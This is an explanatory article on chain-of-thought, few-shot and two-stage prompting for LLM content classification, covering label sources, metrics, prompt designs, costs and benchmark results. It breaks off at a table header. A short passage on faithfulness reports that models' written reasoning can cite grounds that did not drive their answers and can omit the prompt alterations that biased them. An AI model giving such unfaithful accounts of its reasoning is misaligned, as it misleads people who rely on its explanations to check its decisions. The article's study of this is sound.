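# Chain-of-thought prompting for content classification: few-shot and two-stage designs and how reliable they are

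## Content classification and how its accuracy is judged

Content classification means assigning a text to one or more categories from a fixed list, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". People first did this by hand, then trained a separate program for each task on hand-labelled texts. Many now use a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The user puts the instructions, the categories and the text into a prompt, and the model writes back a label. Often the prompt also tells the model to reason in writing before it chooses. Researchers have tested whether this reasoning makes the labels more accurate or only makes them look better justified. These tests need a standard of accuracy, which for many texts is open to dispute.

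Social media companies use such labels to decide which posts to take down. Meta aims to hand more than 90% of its review work for some types of content to AI by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Social scientists use the labels as data. They have models code stance, ideology or hate speech in collections far too large for a human team to code, and a growing share of empirical social science relies on the results, according to *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). AI developers have one model grade another's answers, for instance by picking the more helpful of two chatbot replies.

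### One task and its guidelines

In *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, for example, Kennedy, Atari, Davani and colleagues (2022) had at least three annotators label each of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab for hate speech. The coding rules drew on law, psychology, sociology and earlier hate-speech research. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave language models a short guideline for the same posts. The guideline defines a post as hate speech if it degrades people over a protected characteristic such as race or religion, encourages violence, or contains profanity, slurs or other offensive language, even if that language targets no one.

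The guideline is harder to apply to actual posts than it looks. Ni and colleagues print a few posts with the share of annotators who called each one hateful. A post cheering on Facebook employees who had challenged the company's liberal culture got 0. A line about a minority that "will outbreed you" got 0.50. A post that called liberals animals and told them to get out of America got 0.75, although it contains an obscenity and the guideline, read literally, therefore required annotators to call it hateful. If the annotators worked from the same wording, as Ni and colleagues think likely, a quarter of them either overlooked the clause on obscenity or declined to apply it.

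The post about liberals gets a different label under Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, over characteristics such as race, religious affiliation, disability or sex. Political allegiance is not on the list, so the post falls outside Meta's definition regardless of how three quarters of the Gab annotators judged it.

### Where reference labels come from

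Researchers score a classifier by comparing its output with a reference label, the label that counts as correct in the test. The score depends heavily on who supplied that label. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, along with complaints from some Meta staff that the systems miss nuance. The 13% figure is hard to interpret without knowing who decided what counted as a mistake.

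The reference label is usually the majority vote of annotators. A post that 75% of them call hateful gets the same "hateful" label as one they all call hateful, and a post that 25% call hateful is labelled "not hateful". A tie produces no label, and Ni and colleagues drop tied posts when they score models against the majority. The vote records how readers perceive a text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, consider that appropriate for toxicity and hate speech, where readers' perceptions are part of what researchers want to know. It works less well when the label is meant to match a fact. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters misread the same cue when they scored speed-dating transcripts for romantic attraction. The model's scores correlated with the humans'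 at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged contact details.

Other studies take the label from an expert trained in the concept at issue, but even trained people can disagree. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), doctoral students in political science, each independently labelled 100 texts for each of 14 published studies. Any two of them agreed on almost 99% of the texts when labelling negative campaigning, but on only 53% when labelling emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. They had no practice round and were not specialists in all 14 subjects, so a trained team would probably agree more often.

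A text's author can also label it. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, and an explanation of why the first was sarcastic. Three other people then labelled each tweet in part of the collection, and the majority label was used. The majority missed 30% of the tweets meant sarcastically, and 45% of the tweets they marked as sarcastic were not meant that way. An author's label is good evidence of what the author meant but not of how readers will take the post, so a moderator would be unlikely to rely on it to decide whether an insult was hateful.

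A classification task is subjective when careful, informed people can reasonably disagree about the label. Researchers apply the term to tests with quite different kinds of reference label. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), a comparison of reasoning methods for classification, treats two sets of tweets as subjective, one labelled for irony by outside annotators and the other labelled for sarcasm by the people who wrote them. A model does well on the irony tweets by predicting readers' judgments and on the sarcasm tweets by identifying the writer's intention, which Oprea and Magdy found readers often get wrong.

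Labels for a subjective task can be disputed whatever their source. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model and a human coder differ, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the coding rule may allow more than one defensible reading. Comparison with a single human label cannot distinguish these cases. The researchers took a task on which they had agreed poorly, replaced its vague instructions with clearer definitions and explicit exclusions, and labelled the same texts again. Agreement among them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that gain may have come from having written the new rules themselves, but several language models, which had not written them, also reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human coders under the new instructions. Much of the apparent error therefore came from the original rule,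 though a fair amount of disagreement remained under the better one.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of all texts on which the classifier's label matches the reference label. The other common measures look at one category at a time. Precision for "sarcastic" is the share of the texts flagged as sarcastic that really are, going by the reference labels. Recall is the share of the sarcastic texts that the classifier flagged. F1 combines them:

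F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and it stays low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

The English sarcasm test in *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (iSarcasmEval), by Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), has 200 tweets that are sarcastic according to the people who wrote them and 1,200 that are not. A bad classifier could flag nearly all of these tweets or none of them.

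| | Flags nearly everything | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic tweets caught, of 200 | 190 | 0 |
| Other tweets wrongly flagged, of 1,200 | 990 | 0 |
| Recall for "sarcastic" | 95% | 0% |
| Precision for "sarcastic" | 16% (190 of 1,180) | undefined |
| Accuracy | 28.6% | 85.7% |
| F1 for "sarcastic" | 0.275 | 0 |
| F1 for "not sarcastic" | 0.296 | 0.923 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.286 | 0.462 |

The classifier that flags many texts as sarcastic looks excellent if we measure only recall, while the one that never flags any has respectable accuracy. Both do worse on macro-F1, but the classifier that never flags sarcasm still scores higher than the other.

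Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, behaved much like the heavy flagger when Guo and colleagues had it answer this test without reasoning. It scored 28.55% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.2855, mislabeling about 1,000 of the 1,400 tweets. Only 200 of the tweets are sarcastic, so at least 800 of the errors must have been false alarms, provided the model always answered with one of the two labels. Not all models lean this way. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which tested three models on six social-science tasks, found that some avoid harmful labels and others overapply them.

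Scores on the same dataset may not be comparable either. Guo and colleagues report macro-F1, whereas Abu Farha and colleagues ranked competition entrants by F1 for the sarcastic category alone. The winner scored 0.605. The imaginary classifier that flags heavily would score 0.275 on this measure, the same as the weaker of the organisers' two baseline programs.

It is often useful to look at precision and recall separately. Li and colleagues collected 729 social media posts whose authors had marked the emotions they were expressing, then asked other people and language models to name those emotions. The models reached a macro-F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for annotators who differed on at least two of these. The models found more of the reported emotions than the demographically similar annotators did (recall of 0.50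 against 0.29), but the emotions they named were correct no more often (average precision was 0.38 for both).

An average score also doesn't show whether errors are more common in some people's texts than in others'. Pita describes work by Ashwin and colleagues, who had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using nineteen codes developed by trained sociologists. The best model averaged an F1 of 0.41. On ten of the codes, its errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed. In one case, this produced a difference between groups that was absent from the interviews. A conventional classifier trained on the sociologists' labels had errors that varied in this way on one code.

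### Ways of asking for a label

A direct answer is a label with no written reasoning before it. A few-shot prompt includes a few texts with their labels as examples, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. A chain of thought is text in which the model reasons step by step before it gives its label. Guo and colleagues elicit one by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to an otherwise unchanged prompt. *Evaluation is all you need* (Weber and Reichardt, 2024), a primer for social scientists, describes combining few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting by including reasoning in the examples. A reasoning model writes long reasoning before it answers, even without being prompted to, because it was trained with reinforcement learning, which here means training that rewards answers a computer can check.

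Guo and colleagues represent a direct answer as a step from the text *x* to the label *y*, and a chain of thought as a path from *x* through the reasoning *z* to *y*. This notation suggests that the label depends on what the reasoning contains, but that hypothesis needs testing.

### Better labels and better-looking labels

To test whether a chain of thought improves labels, a researcher runs the same model on the same texts with and without one, and scores both sets of labels against the same reference. Agreement with the reference labels cannot show whether the reasoning reflects what produced a label. Pita argues that a model can reach a correct label through a surface feature that happens to correlate with the category, without testing what the definition requires. The chain of thought then gives reasons for the label, but does not show that the model used them to reach it.

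Reasoning is plausible if a reader finds it sensible and it fits the label. It is faithful if it reflects what led the model to the label. *State over Tokens* (2025), which takes the distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), compares a chain of thought to a proof, in that its steps may validly lead to the conclusion even if the model's computation reached it another way.

A tweet in Oprea and Magdy's collection describes staring into the fridge and never choosing anything as a cool way to diet. Its author intended it as sarcasm. The following four invented cases show how a model might handle it.

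| | Reasoning improves the label | Reasoning does not improve the label |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model's direct answer is "not sarcastic". It then writes that nobody diets by staring into a fridge, and this leads it to "sarcastic". | The model's direct answer is "sarcastic". It then writes that the tweet offers a diet tip, and this misreading leads it to "not sarcastic". |
| Unfaithful | The model's direct answer is "not sarcastic". It then writes the sentence about fridges and switches to "sarcastic", but the word "cool" caused the switch. | The model answers "sarcastic" with or without reasoning. It writes the sentence about fridges, which has no effect on the label. |

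In three of the four cases, a reader sees the same sensible sentence beside the same correct label. The label is better than the direct answer in only two of those three, and the sentence caused the improvement in only one. In the bottom right case, the model would have given the same label anyway, and the added reason only makes it look better.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a fluent rationale can help an annotator or suggest a hypothesis, and disputes only that it shows what drove the decision. Faithfulness can also change independently of accuracy. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) cites the RFEval study, in which reinforcement-learning-style training could make reasoning less faithful while accuracy held steady.

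Faithfulness is also much harder to measure. Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts across tasks and models. Turpin and colleagues (2023), for example, altered prompts to push models towards particular answers. The answers shifted, but the models' written reasoning gave other grounds for them and didn't mention the alterations.

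## How few-shot and two-stage prompts are built

Suppose a researcher wants a model to label this invented post as "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic": "Another three-hour speech from Mayor Dunn. Where would we be without her?" Either a supporter of the mayor or someone who resented sitting through the speech could have written it. In this example the author was being sarcastic, so the reference label is "sarcastic". The researcher has to decide what to put in the prompt and how many calls to make. A call is one prompt sent to the model and the output that comes back.

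### Labels without reasoning

The shortest prompt asks for the label and nothing else:

> Is this post sarcastic? Output only "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic".
> Another three-hour speech from Mayor Dunn. Where would we be without her?

The post sounds grateful on the surface, so a model might label it "not sarcastic". Given the post *x* and the instructions, the model assigns each label *y* a probability p(y|x). When it answers directly, the model samples *y* from p(y|x) or takes the most probable label.

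A few-shot prompt puts some labelled posts before the new one:

> My train is an hour late again. Fantastic service. Label: sarcastic
> The library now opens on Sundays. So pleased. Label: not sarcastic
> Another three-hour speech from Mayor Dunn. Where would we be without her? Label:

The output is still a bare label, say "sarcastic" this time. With *D* for the examples, the model draws *y* from p(y|x, D).

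Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, say that examples give the model evidence to consult and show it what form the answer should take. The choice of examples matters a good deal. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had the open-weight model Mistral sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. The model's F1, weighted by category size, rose from 0.55 to 0.77 when the prompt also included the 20 labelled reports most similar to the one being classified. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in every comparison. Much of the gain came from the labels of the similar texts. A simple program that used no language model and gave each new text the most common label among similar texts recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement on the two tasks where examples helped most.

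Examples can also change which labels a model predicts. When Mishra and colleagues kept the example texts but swapped two of their labels, the predictions moved towards the swapped labels. But predictions also depend on the model's task prior, its tendency to label in certain ways whatever examples the prompt contains. When Sun and colleagues used "negative" as the label for favourable film reviews and "positive" for unfavourable ones, accuracy fell from about 97% to 65%, so the model adopted the reversed meanings for many reviews but far from all.

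### Reasoning inside the examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. Each of their examples was a triple of input, chain of thought and output. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of maths problems. They also tested commonsense and symbolic puzzles, which have settled answers in a way that sarcasm often doesn't. For the post about the mayor, the prompt might be:

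> My train is an hour late again. Fantastic service.
> Reasoning: An hour's delay is bad service, so the writer doesn't mean the praise. Label: sarcastic
> The library now opens on Sundays. So pleased.
> Reasoning: Longer opening hours are welcome, so the pleasure is probably real. Label: not sarcastic
> Another three-hour speech from Mayor Dunn. Where would we be without her?
> Reasoning:

The model continues from there, perhaps with "Few people want a three-hour speech, so the thanks are probably mocking. Label: sarcastic". It has drawn some reasoning *z* from p(z|x), and then a label from p(y|x, z), all in one call. (The examples *D* belong in both expressions, but it is simpler to leave them out.) Another run might produce different reasoning and a different label. The probability of ending up with a given label is therefore a sum over everything the model might have written on the way:

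P(y) = Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z), summed over all possible *z*

A single run samples one reasoning chain, *z*. Self-consistency samples several chains and takes the majority label, which Guo and colleagues describe as an approximation to this sum. Sampling ten chains takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one.

The reasoning has to come before the label, because a language model writes from left to right and nothing it writes after the label can change the label. Wei and colleagues tested this on maths problems by moving the chain of thought after the answer, and the model did about as well as it did with no reasoning. It also did no better when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from the extra length alone.

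Some labelling prompts put the label first. The template in *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) asks for an answer and then a brief explanation. The output has the same two parts as a chain of thought, but the model answers directly and justifies the answer afterwards.

### One call to reason, another to label

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples, added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and used a second call to get the answer.

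| Call | Prompt | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The post, then: Is this sarcastic or not sarcastic? Let's think step by step. | The writer mentions a three-hour speech and then thanks the mayor. Few people enjoy speeches that long, so the thanks are probably mocking. |
| 2 | Everything in the first prompt and output, then: Therefore, the label is | sarcastic |

Kojima and colleagues used a second call to get the answer in a usable format. Wei's examples all end the same way, and the model copies the pattern. Without examples, the reasoning has no fixed ending, so Kojima and colleagues appended a phrase that only a label could sensibly complete. In Weber and Reichardt's version for chat models, the user first asks a reasoning question about the text, then requests the classification in a later message, with the earlier messages kept in the conversation.

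In the two-stage design, the second call receives both the post *x* and the reasoning *z*, so the label *y* still comes from p(y|x, z), as with Wei's prompt. Separating the calls lets the researcher add instructions, switch to another model, correct the reasoning or remove the post before the second call.

A prompt without examples can also get both the reasoning and the label in one call. In *Prompt Selection Matters*, Abraham, Arnal and Marie (2025) told the model in a hate-speech task to explain its reasoning first and then write only the label on a new line.

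*HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies the two-call design to offensive posts. The first prompt asks the model whether a post is offensive and why, so the output already contains both a class *C* and a rationale *R*. In the paper's notation, where *P* is the post, the first call is p([C; R]|P) and the second is p(C|R, P). If the rationale contains a verdict, the second call may do little more than copy it. In the mayor example, too, the first output almost states the label by the end.

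### Explaining labels that are already known

Writing reasoning for examples takes time, and a model can do it instead. In explain-then-annotate, which He, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AnnoLLM*, proposed, the model first explains examples whose labels people have already supplied. A prompt for the train post would be:

> My train is an hour late again. Fantastic service.
> The label is "sarcastic". Briefly explain why.

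The output might be "The writer praises the service straight after reporting a long delay." The researcher puts a few such explanations into a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, which a model then uses to label the post about the mayor and every other new post. He et al. used ChatGPT to write the explanations and an earlier OpenAI model to do the labelling. For an example with text *x*ᵢ and label *y*ᵢ, the explanation comes from p(z|xᵢ, yᵢ). For a new post the label is unknown, so the reasoning comes from p(z|x), as before.

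Giving the model the correct label before it writes an explanation keeps it from justifying a wrong one. He and colleagues show this with a task in which the model judges whether an advertising keyword is relevant to a search. The search was for a way to use Google Data Studio with SharePoint, the keyword concerned a tool for moving files, and the reference label was "Bad", meaning irrelevant. When they asked for five explanations without revealing the label, four supported "Bad" and one supported "Not bad" on the grounds that the keyword was somewhat relevant.

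But a model given the label may also produce a poor argument for it. Sun and colleagues had a model write clues and reasoning for labelled examples in much the same way. One film review, labelled "positive", described a director's work as more a shocking history lesson than a drama. The model's reasoning listed "more", "shocking" and "drama" as positive words. The label is right, but a model that imitated this argument would learn to find support for a conclusion wherever it could.

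Labels can leak into explanations less directly. In one version of their method, Yang and colleagues gave the model human notes on whom a post targets and what it implies. Posts labelled "not hate" had no such notes, and they used the plain prompt for those. The presence of notes therefore revealed the label, even though the label itself was not in the prompt.

He and colleagues also noticed that their explanations usually began with the answer and then justified it. A labelling model that copies this pattern gives a label before reasoning, and Wei and colleagues found that this order did not help in maths. Removing the opening sentence did not improve the labels, and He and colleagues suspect that their tasks differ from traditional reasoning tasks.

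### Extracting the meaning first

Staged analysis gives each model call a narrower question. *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes chain of contradiction, a method that treats sarcasm as a mismatch between what a text says on the surface and what its writer means.

| Call | Question about the post | Possible output |
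|---|---|---|
| 1 | What feeling do the words express on the surface? | Gratitude to the mayor. |
| 2 | What does the writer really mean? | The mayor's speeches are far too long. |
| 3 | Do the two agree? If not, the post is probably sarcastic. Output only the label. | sarcastic |

Each call receives the post *x* and all earlier outputs. The model draws the first output *c*₁ from p(c₁|x), the second output *c*₂ from p(c₂|x, c₁) and the label *y* from p(y|x, c₁, c₂). Unlike "Let's think step by step", these prompts contain a theory of the category, which won't fit every case. For example, someone who politely understates a complaint means something other than what the words express, but isn't necessarily being sarcastic.

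Sentiment researchers have built similar sequences. *Application of Multiple Chain-of-Thought in Contrastive Reasoning for Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (2025) describes THOR, which identifies the aspect of the target that a text concerns, infers the opinion about it, and then decides whether that opinion is positive, negative or neutral. The paper also proposes a method in which the model starts from an assumed label and argues for it, but does this for all three labels and then compares the arguments.

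A stricter design removes the post before the final call, so the label comes from p(y|z). The model would have to classify "Surface: gratitude. Meaning: the mayor's speeches are far too long" without seeing the post. If the first stage had written only "The writer thanks the mayor", the final call could not recover the sarcasm.

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained versions of T5, a small language model, to answer either from a human-written explanation alone or from the explanation and the original question together. With the explanation alone, accuracy was about 1 percentage point lower on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and about 6 and 12 points lower on two versions of a commonsense quiz. One quiz question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and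 the explanation is that this usually indicates a good time. The explanation supports "have fun" if one has read the question, but the model had to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question.

The loss was probably small on the sentence task because its annotators had been told to write self-contained explanations. In content classification, a summary is most likely to lose tone and exact wording, which sarcasm often depends on. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) likewise found that one type of explanation did significantly worse by itself than the full report.

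### Examples and calls are separate choices

"Few-shot" describes what the prompt contains, and "two-stage" describes how the work is divided between calls. A researcher can choose either, both or neither.

| | One call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Direct answer; reasoning with the label on a new line (Abraham and colleagues) | Reason, then extract the label (Kojima and colleagues); chain of contradiction (Yao and colleagues) |
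| Examples | Few-shot prompt; few-shot chain of thought (Wei and colleagues) | Explain-then-annotate (He and colleagues); staged analysis with worked examples at each stage |

Explain-then-annotate is a two-stage design. The model writes reasoning in the first call, and the second call uses that reasoning in a few-shot prompt. The first call doesn't include the post to be classified, so the model reasons about that post and labels it in a single call, as it does with Wei's prompt.

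Wei's prompt and Kojima's differ in both their examples and their number of calls, so a difference in accuracy could come from either. To test staging, a researcher would have to keep the examples the same and vary only the number of calls. A prompt can also ask for several steps in a single call. Sun and colleagues' method, CARP, asks for clues, then reasoning, then a label, all in one output.

| Design | What the labelling call receives | Does the model or person writing the reasoning know the label? | Where errors enter |
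|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Post | No reasoning | The judgement itself |
| Few-shot | Post and labelled examples | No reasoning | Also through wrong or unhelpful examples |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Post and examples with reasoning | Yes for the examples, no for the post | Also through poor reasoning, in the examples or about the post |
| Zero-shot chain of thought, two calls | Post and the first call's reasoning | No | The reasoning, or the step from reasoning to label |
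| Explain-then-annotate | Post and examples with model-written explanations | Yes for the examples, no for the post | As for few-shot chain of thought; one bad explanation can affect every post |
| Staged analysis | Post and earlier outputs | Usually no | Any stage, though later calls can recheck the post |
| Staged analysis, post hidden | Earlier outputs only | Usually no | Any stage, and anything the earlier outputs leave out |

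### How errors pass between stages

Suppose that the first call finds the decisive cue in 90% of posts. For the post about the mayor, the cue is that few people welcome a three-hour speech. With the cue, the second call is right 95% of the time. Without it, the second call can only guess between two labels and is right 50% of the time. The accuracy of the whole pipeline is:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.855 + 0.050 = 0.905

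The pipeline labels 90.5% of posts correctly, a lower rate than its second stage achieves when it has the input it needs. If a direct answer is right on 92% of the same posts, splitting the task into two stages has made the labels less accurate. Perfecting either stage alone would raise the pipeline's accuracy to 95%.

The 50% figure depends on the design. If the second call also receives the post, it may notice what the first call missed. If it were right on 80% of those posts, the pipeline's accuracy would reach 93.5%. But the first call may write a confident misreading, such as "The writer admires the mayor's stamina", rather than nothing useful. If the second call followed such misreadings and was right on only 20% of those posts, accuracy would fall to 87.5%. Visible reasoning can therefore do more harm than a missing cue, because a wrong argument can lead the second call to the wrong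 label.

A longer chain of reasoning has more steps that can be wrong. *Rethinking Offensive Text Detection as a Multi-Hop Reasoning Problem* (2022) represents an indirectly offensive remark as a chain of implied statements, and its simplest model multiplies the steps' scores as if the steps were independent. Under that assumption, three steps that are each correct 90% of the time are all correct only 72.9% of the time.

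A wrong step does not always produce a wrong label, though. Suppose chain of contradiction classifies both the surface feeling and the real meaning as positive or negative, gets each right 90% of the time independently, and always compares them correctly. It would get both right for 81% of posts and both wrong for another 1%, where the label would still be correct. For example, a model that read the post about the mayor as hostile on the surface and grateful underneath would still find a mismatch and answer "sarcastic". In total, 82% of labels would be correct, including the 1% reached for entirely wrong reasons. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model will tend to misread an obscure post at every stage.

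### Cost, unreadable labels and inspection

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers usually charge by the token, with a higher rate for output than for input. The illustrative figures below assume 80 tokens for the instructions and post, 35 for a labelled example, 60 for each piece of reasoning or analysis, 15 for each follow-up instruction and 2 for a label.

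| Design | Input tokens per post | Output tokens per post |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80 | 2 |
| Few-shot, four examples | 220 | 2 |
| Few-shot chain of thought, four examples | 460 | 62 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought, two calls | 235 | 62 |
| Chain of contradiction, three calls | 465 | 122 |

Few-shot prompts use extra tokens to resend their examples with every post, and staged prompts use them to resend earlier outputs. Explain-then-annotate needs the same computation per post as few-shot chain of thought, plus one short call for each example at the start. Those initial calls add little computation with four or eight fixed examples. Sun and colleagues choose different examples for each new text, so they need clues and reasoning for the whole training set in advance.

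In practice, reasoning can run much longer than 60 tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on problems other than content labelling, and the model averaged 8,728 tokens with its built-in reasoning on and 1,943 with it off. Guo and colleagues found that methods that sample or search through many chains often use 10 to 100 times as many tokens. Voting at every step of a staged prompt multiplies the number of tokens again, so *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) leaves it out.

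A program then has to find the label in the output. Even direct answers can be hard to parse. Abraham and colleagues mention replies such as "The message is conservative" or "right-wing" where the prompt asked for the one word "conservative". Written reasoning is harder still because it may mention several labels before the final one. Abraham and colleagues take the last word of the output, which works for "hateful" and "non-hateful" but would turn both "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic" into "sarcastic". The program in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looks for answers in a marked box and reads from the last box to the first, so that a provisional answer doesn't count.

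Failure rates vary widely. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) extracted an answer from every output of Google's Gemma-3-27B, but failed on 98.7% of outputs from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Failures seem to be more common with long lists of categories. When Mishra and colleagues attached definitions to the wrong labels, about 1% of Mistral's outputs were invalid with 8 or 12 categories, and 8.6% with 49. Examples help reduce failures, as Kojima's account of the second call would suggest. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports far fewer unreadable answers to bar exam questions when the prompt included an example.

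Many failures come from formatting rather than judgement. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested nine models that had to fill in a fixed data format, and 60.5% of the failures came from formatting marks wrapped around the output. Software can prevent some of these failures by restricting the model to text that fits the format. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) does this with a format that gives each annotation one field for the reason and another for the category. If the reason field comes first, the model writes a chain of thought before it picks the category, all in one call.

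Researchers also handle unreadable outputs differently, which can change how useful reasoning appears to be. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* counts them as wrong, whereas *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* excludes them from its accuracy figures and reports their frequency separately. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), GPT-4o produced 22 unreadable outputs, some of them labels in Polish, and the researchers recorded such cases as "not offensive" or "not polite". This hardly matters with so few failures, but at a rate of several per cent it would make a model seem less likely to label texts offensive or polite than it is.

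In Kojima and colleagues' tests on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, direct answers scored 12.7% when the prompt ended with a phrase tailored to yes/no answers and 54.3% when it ended with a plain "The answer is". Guessing would score about 50%, so the lower figure probably reflects many answers that were neither yes nor no. The two-call prompt scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the same endings, respectively. The apparent effect of reasoning therefore ranged from a 42-point gain to a 2-point loss, depending on the ending.

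Separate calls are easier to inspect. Taesiri, Macklon and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Pretty Good Zero-Shot Video Game Bug Detectors*, used Kojima's design to identify which event in a description of a video game was a bug. They point out that the design lets a developer see which step the model got wrong. A researcher can also correct the first output and rerun only the second call. With few-shot chain of thought, the researcher can edit the reasoning in the examples, which Sun and colleagues recommend for fixing errors while building a prompt.

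How much the written reasoning reveals about the label depends on what the labelling call receives. When the post is still in the prompt, the model can label it directly and ignore the reasoning. Hiding the post prevents this, since the label then has to come from the reasoning or from the model's task prior, but it doesn't show how the first call produced the reasoning. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a model has to predict a label implicitly before it can write an explanation suited to the task. The first call may therefore choose "sarcastic" because of some surface feature of the post and then write a sensible remark about long speeches, from which the second call concludes that the post is sarcastic.

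## Accuracy with and without written reasoning

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, and found 1,218 such comparisons in 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a simple program could carry out, such as sorting words), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

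The last group ranges from commonsense questions to essay scoring, so its average is a poor guide to any one labelling task. Essay scoring, which is close to content classification, did not improve with reasoning, while results on one private dataset for judging dialogue improved a lot. Sprague and colleagues don't count the 0.7-point difference as a win for reasoning. A chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, and they argue that a fair test would give both the same amount, for instance by combining direct answers to several prompts.

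Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain from written reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Reasoning mostly helped models carry out calculations, where each written step supplies a result that the next one needs. Deciding whether a post is sarcastic involves little calculation of this kind. Models also did much better with reasoning on MMLU's moral scenarios questions, but Sprague and colleagues think this is because each question asks about two scenarios at once and the model has to combine two answers.

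They left out methods that split a problem across several prompts, so most two-stage designs fall outside their figures.

### A benchmark for classification

Guo and colleagues tested classification specifically, between December 2025 and February 2026. They used four small models and five large ones, the newest of which was GPT-5.2. Two of their five English test sets, news topics and question types (whether a question asks for a person, a place, a number and so on), count as objective in their scheme. The other three are the irony and sarcasm tweet sets described earlier and a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The main tests were zero-shot. All prompts shared one template, and the researchers averaged scores over five runs of each combination of model, test set and strategy.

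They compared direct answers with six ways of reasoning. The table gives the average change in macro-F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) relative to direct answers for the five large models, calculated from the published scores.

| Strategy | How it works | News topics | Question types | Sentiment | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | One chain of up to 512 tokens | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
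| Self-consistency | Several chains, then a vote | +1.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Bagging of cues | Several separate fragments of reasoning, each with a tentative label, then combined | +0.6 | +1.7 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Tree of thoughts | Branching lines of reasoning; the best-scoring branch gives the label | −6.6 | −9.8 | −4.4 | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| Graph of thoughts | Like a tree, but branches can merge | −1.7 | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +2.4 |
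| Long chain of thought | One chain of up to 2,048 tokens, which may include checks on earlier steps | +1.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +2.4 | +5.1 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more on subjective tasks, but their scores support this for long chains and not for the plain chain of thought, which most people use. Long chains raise scores by an average of 2.6 points on the three subjective sets and 0.7 on the two objective ones. The plain chain raises them by 0.2 points on the subjective sets and 0.9 on the objective ones. Sentiment scores barely change under most strategies, probably because the large models already score 94 or 95 when they answer directly.

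The averages also conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Irony, direct | Irony, plain chain | Irony, long chain | Sarcasm, direct | Sarcasm, plain chain | Sarcasm, long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
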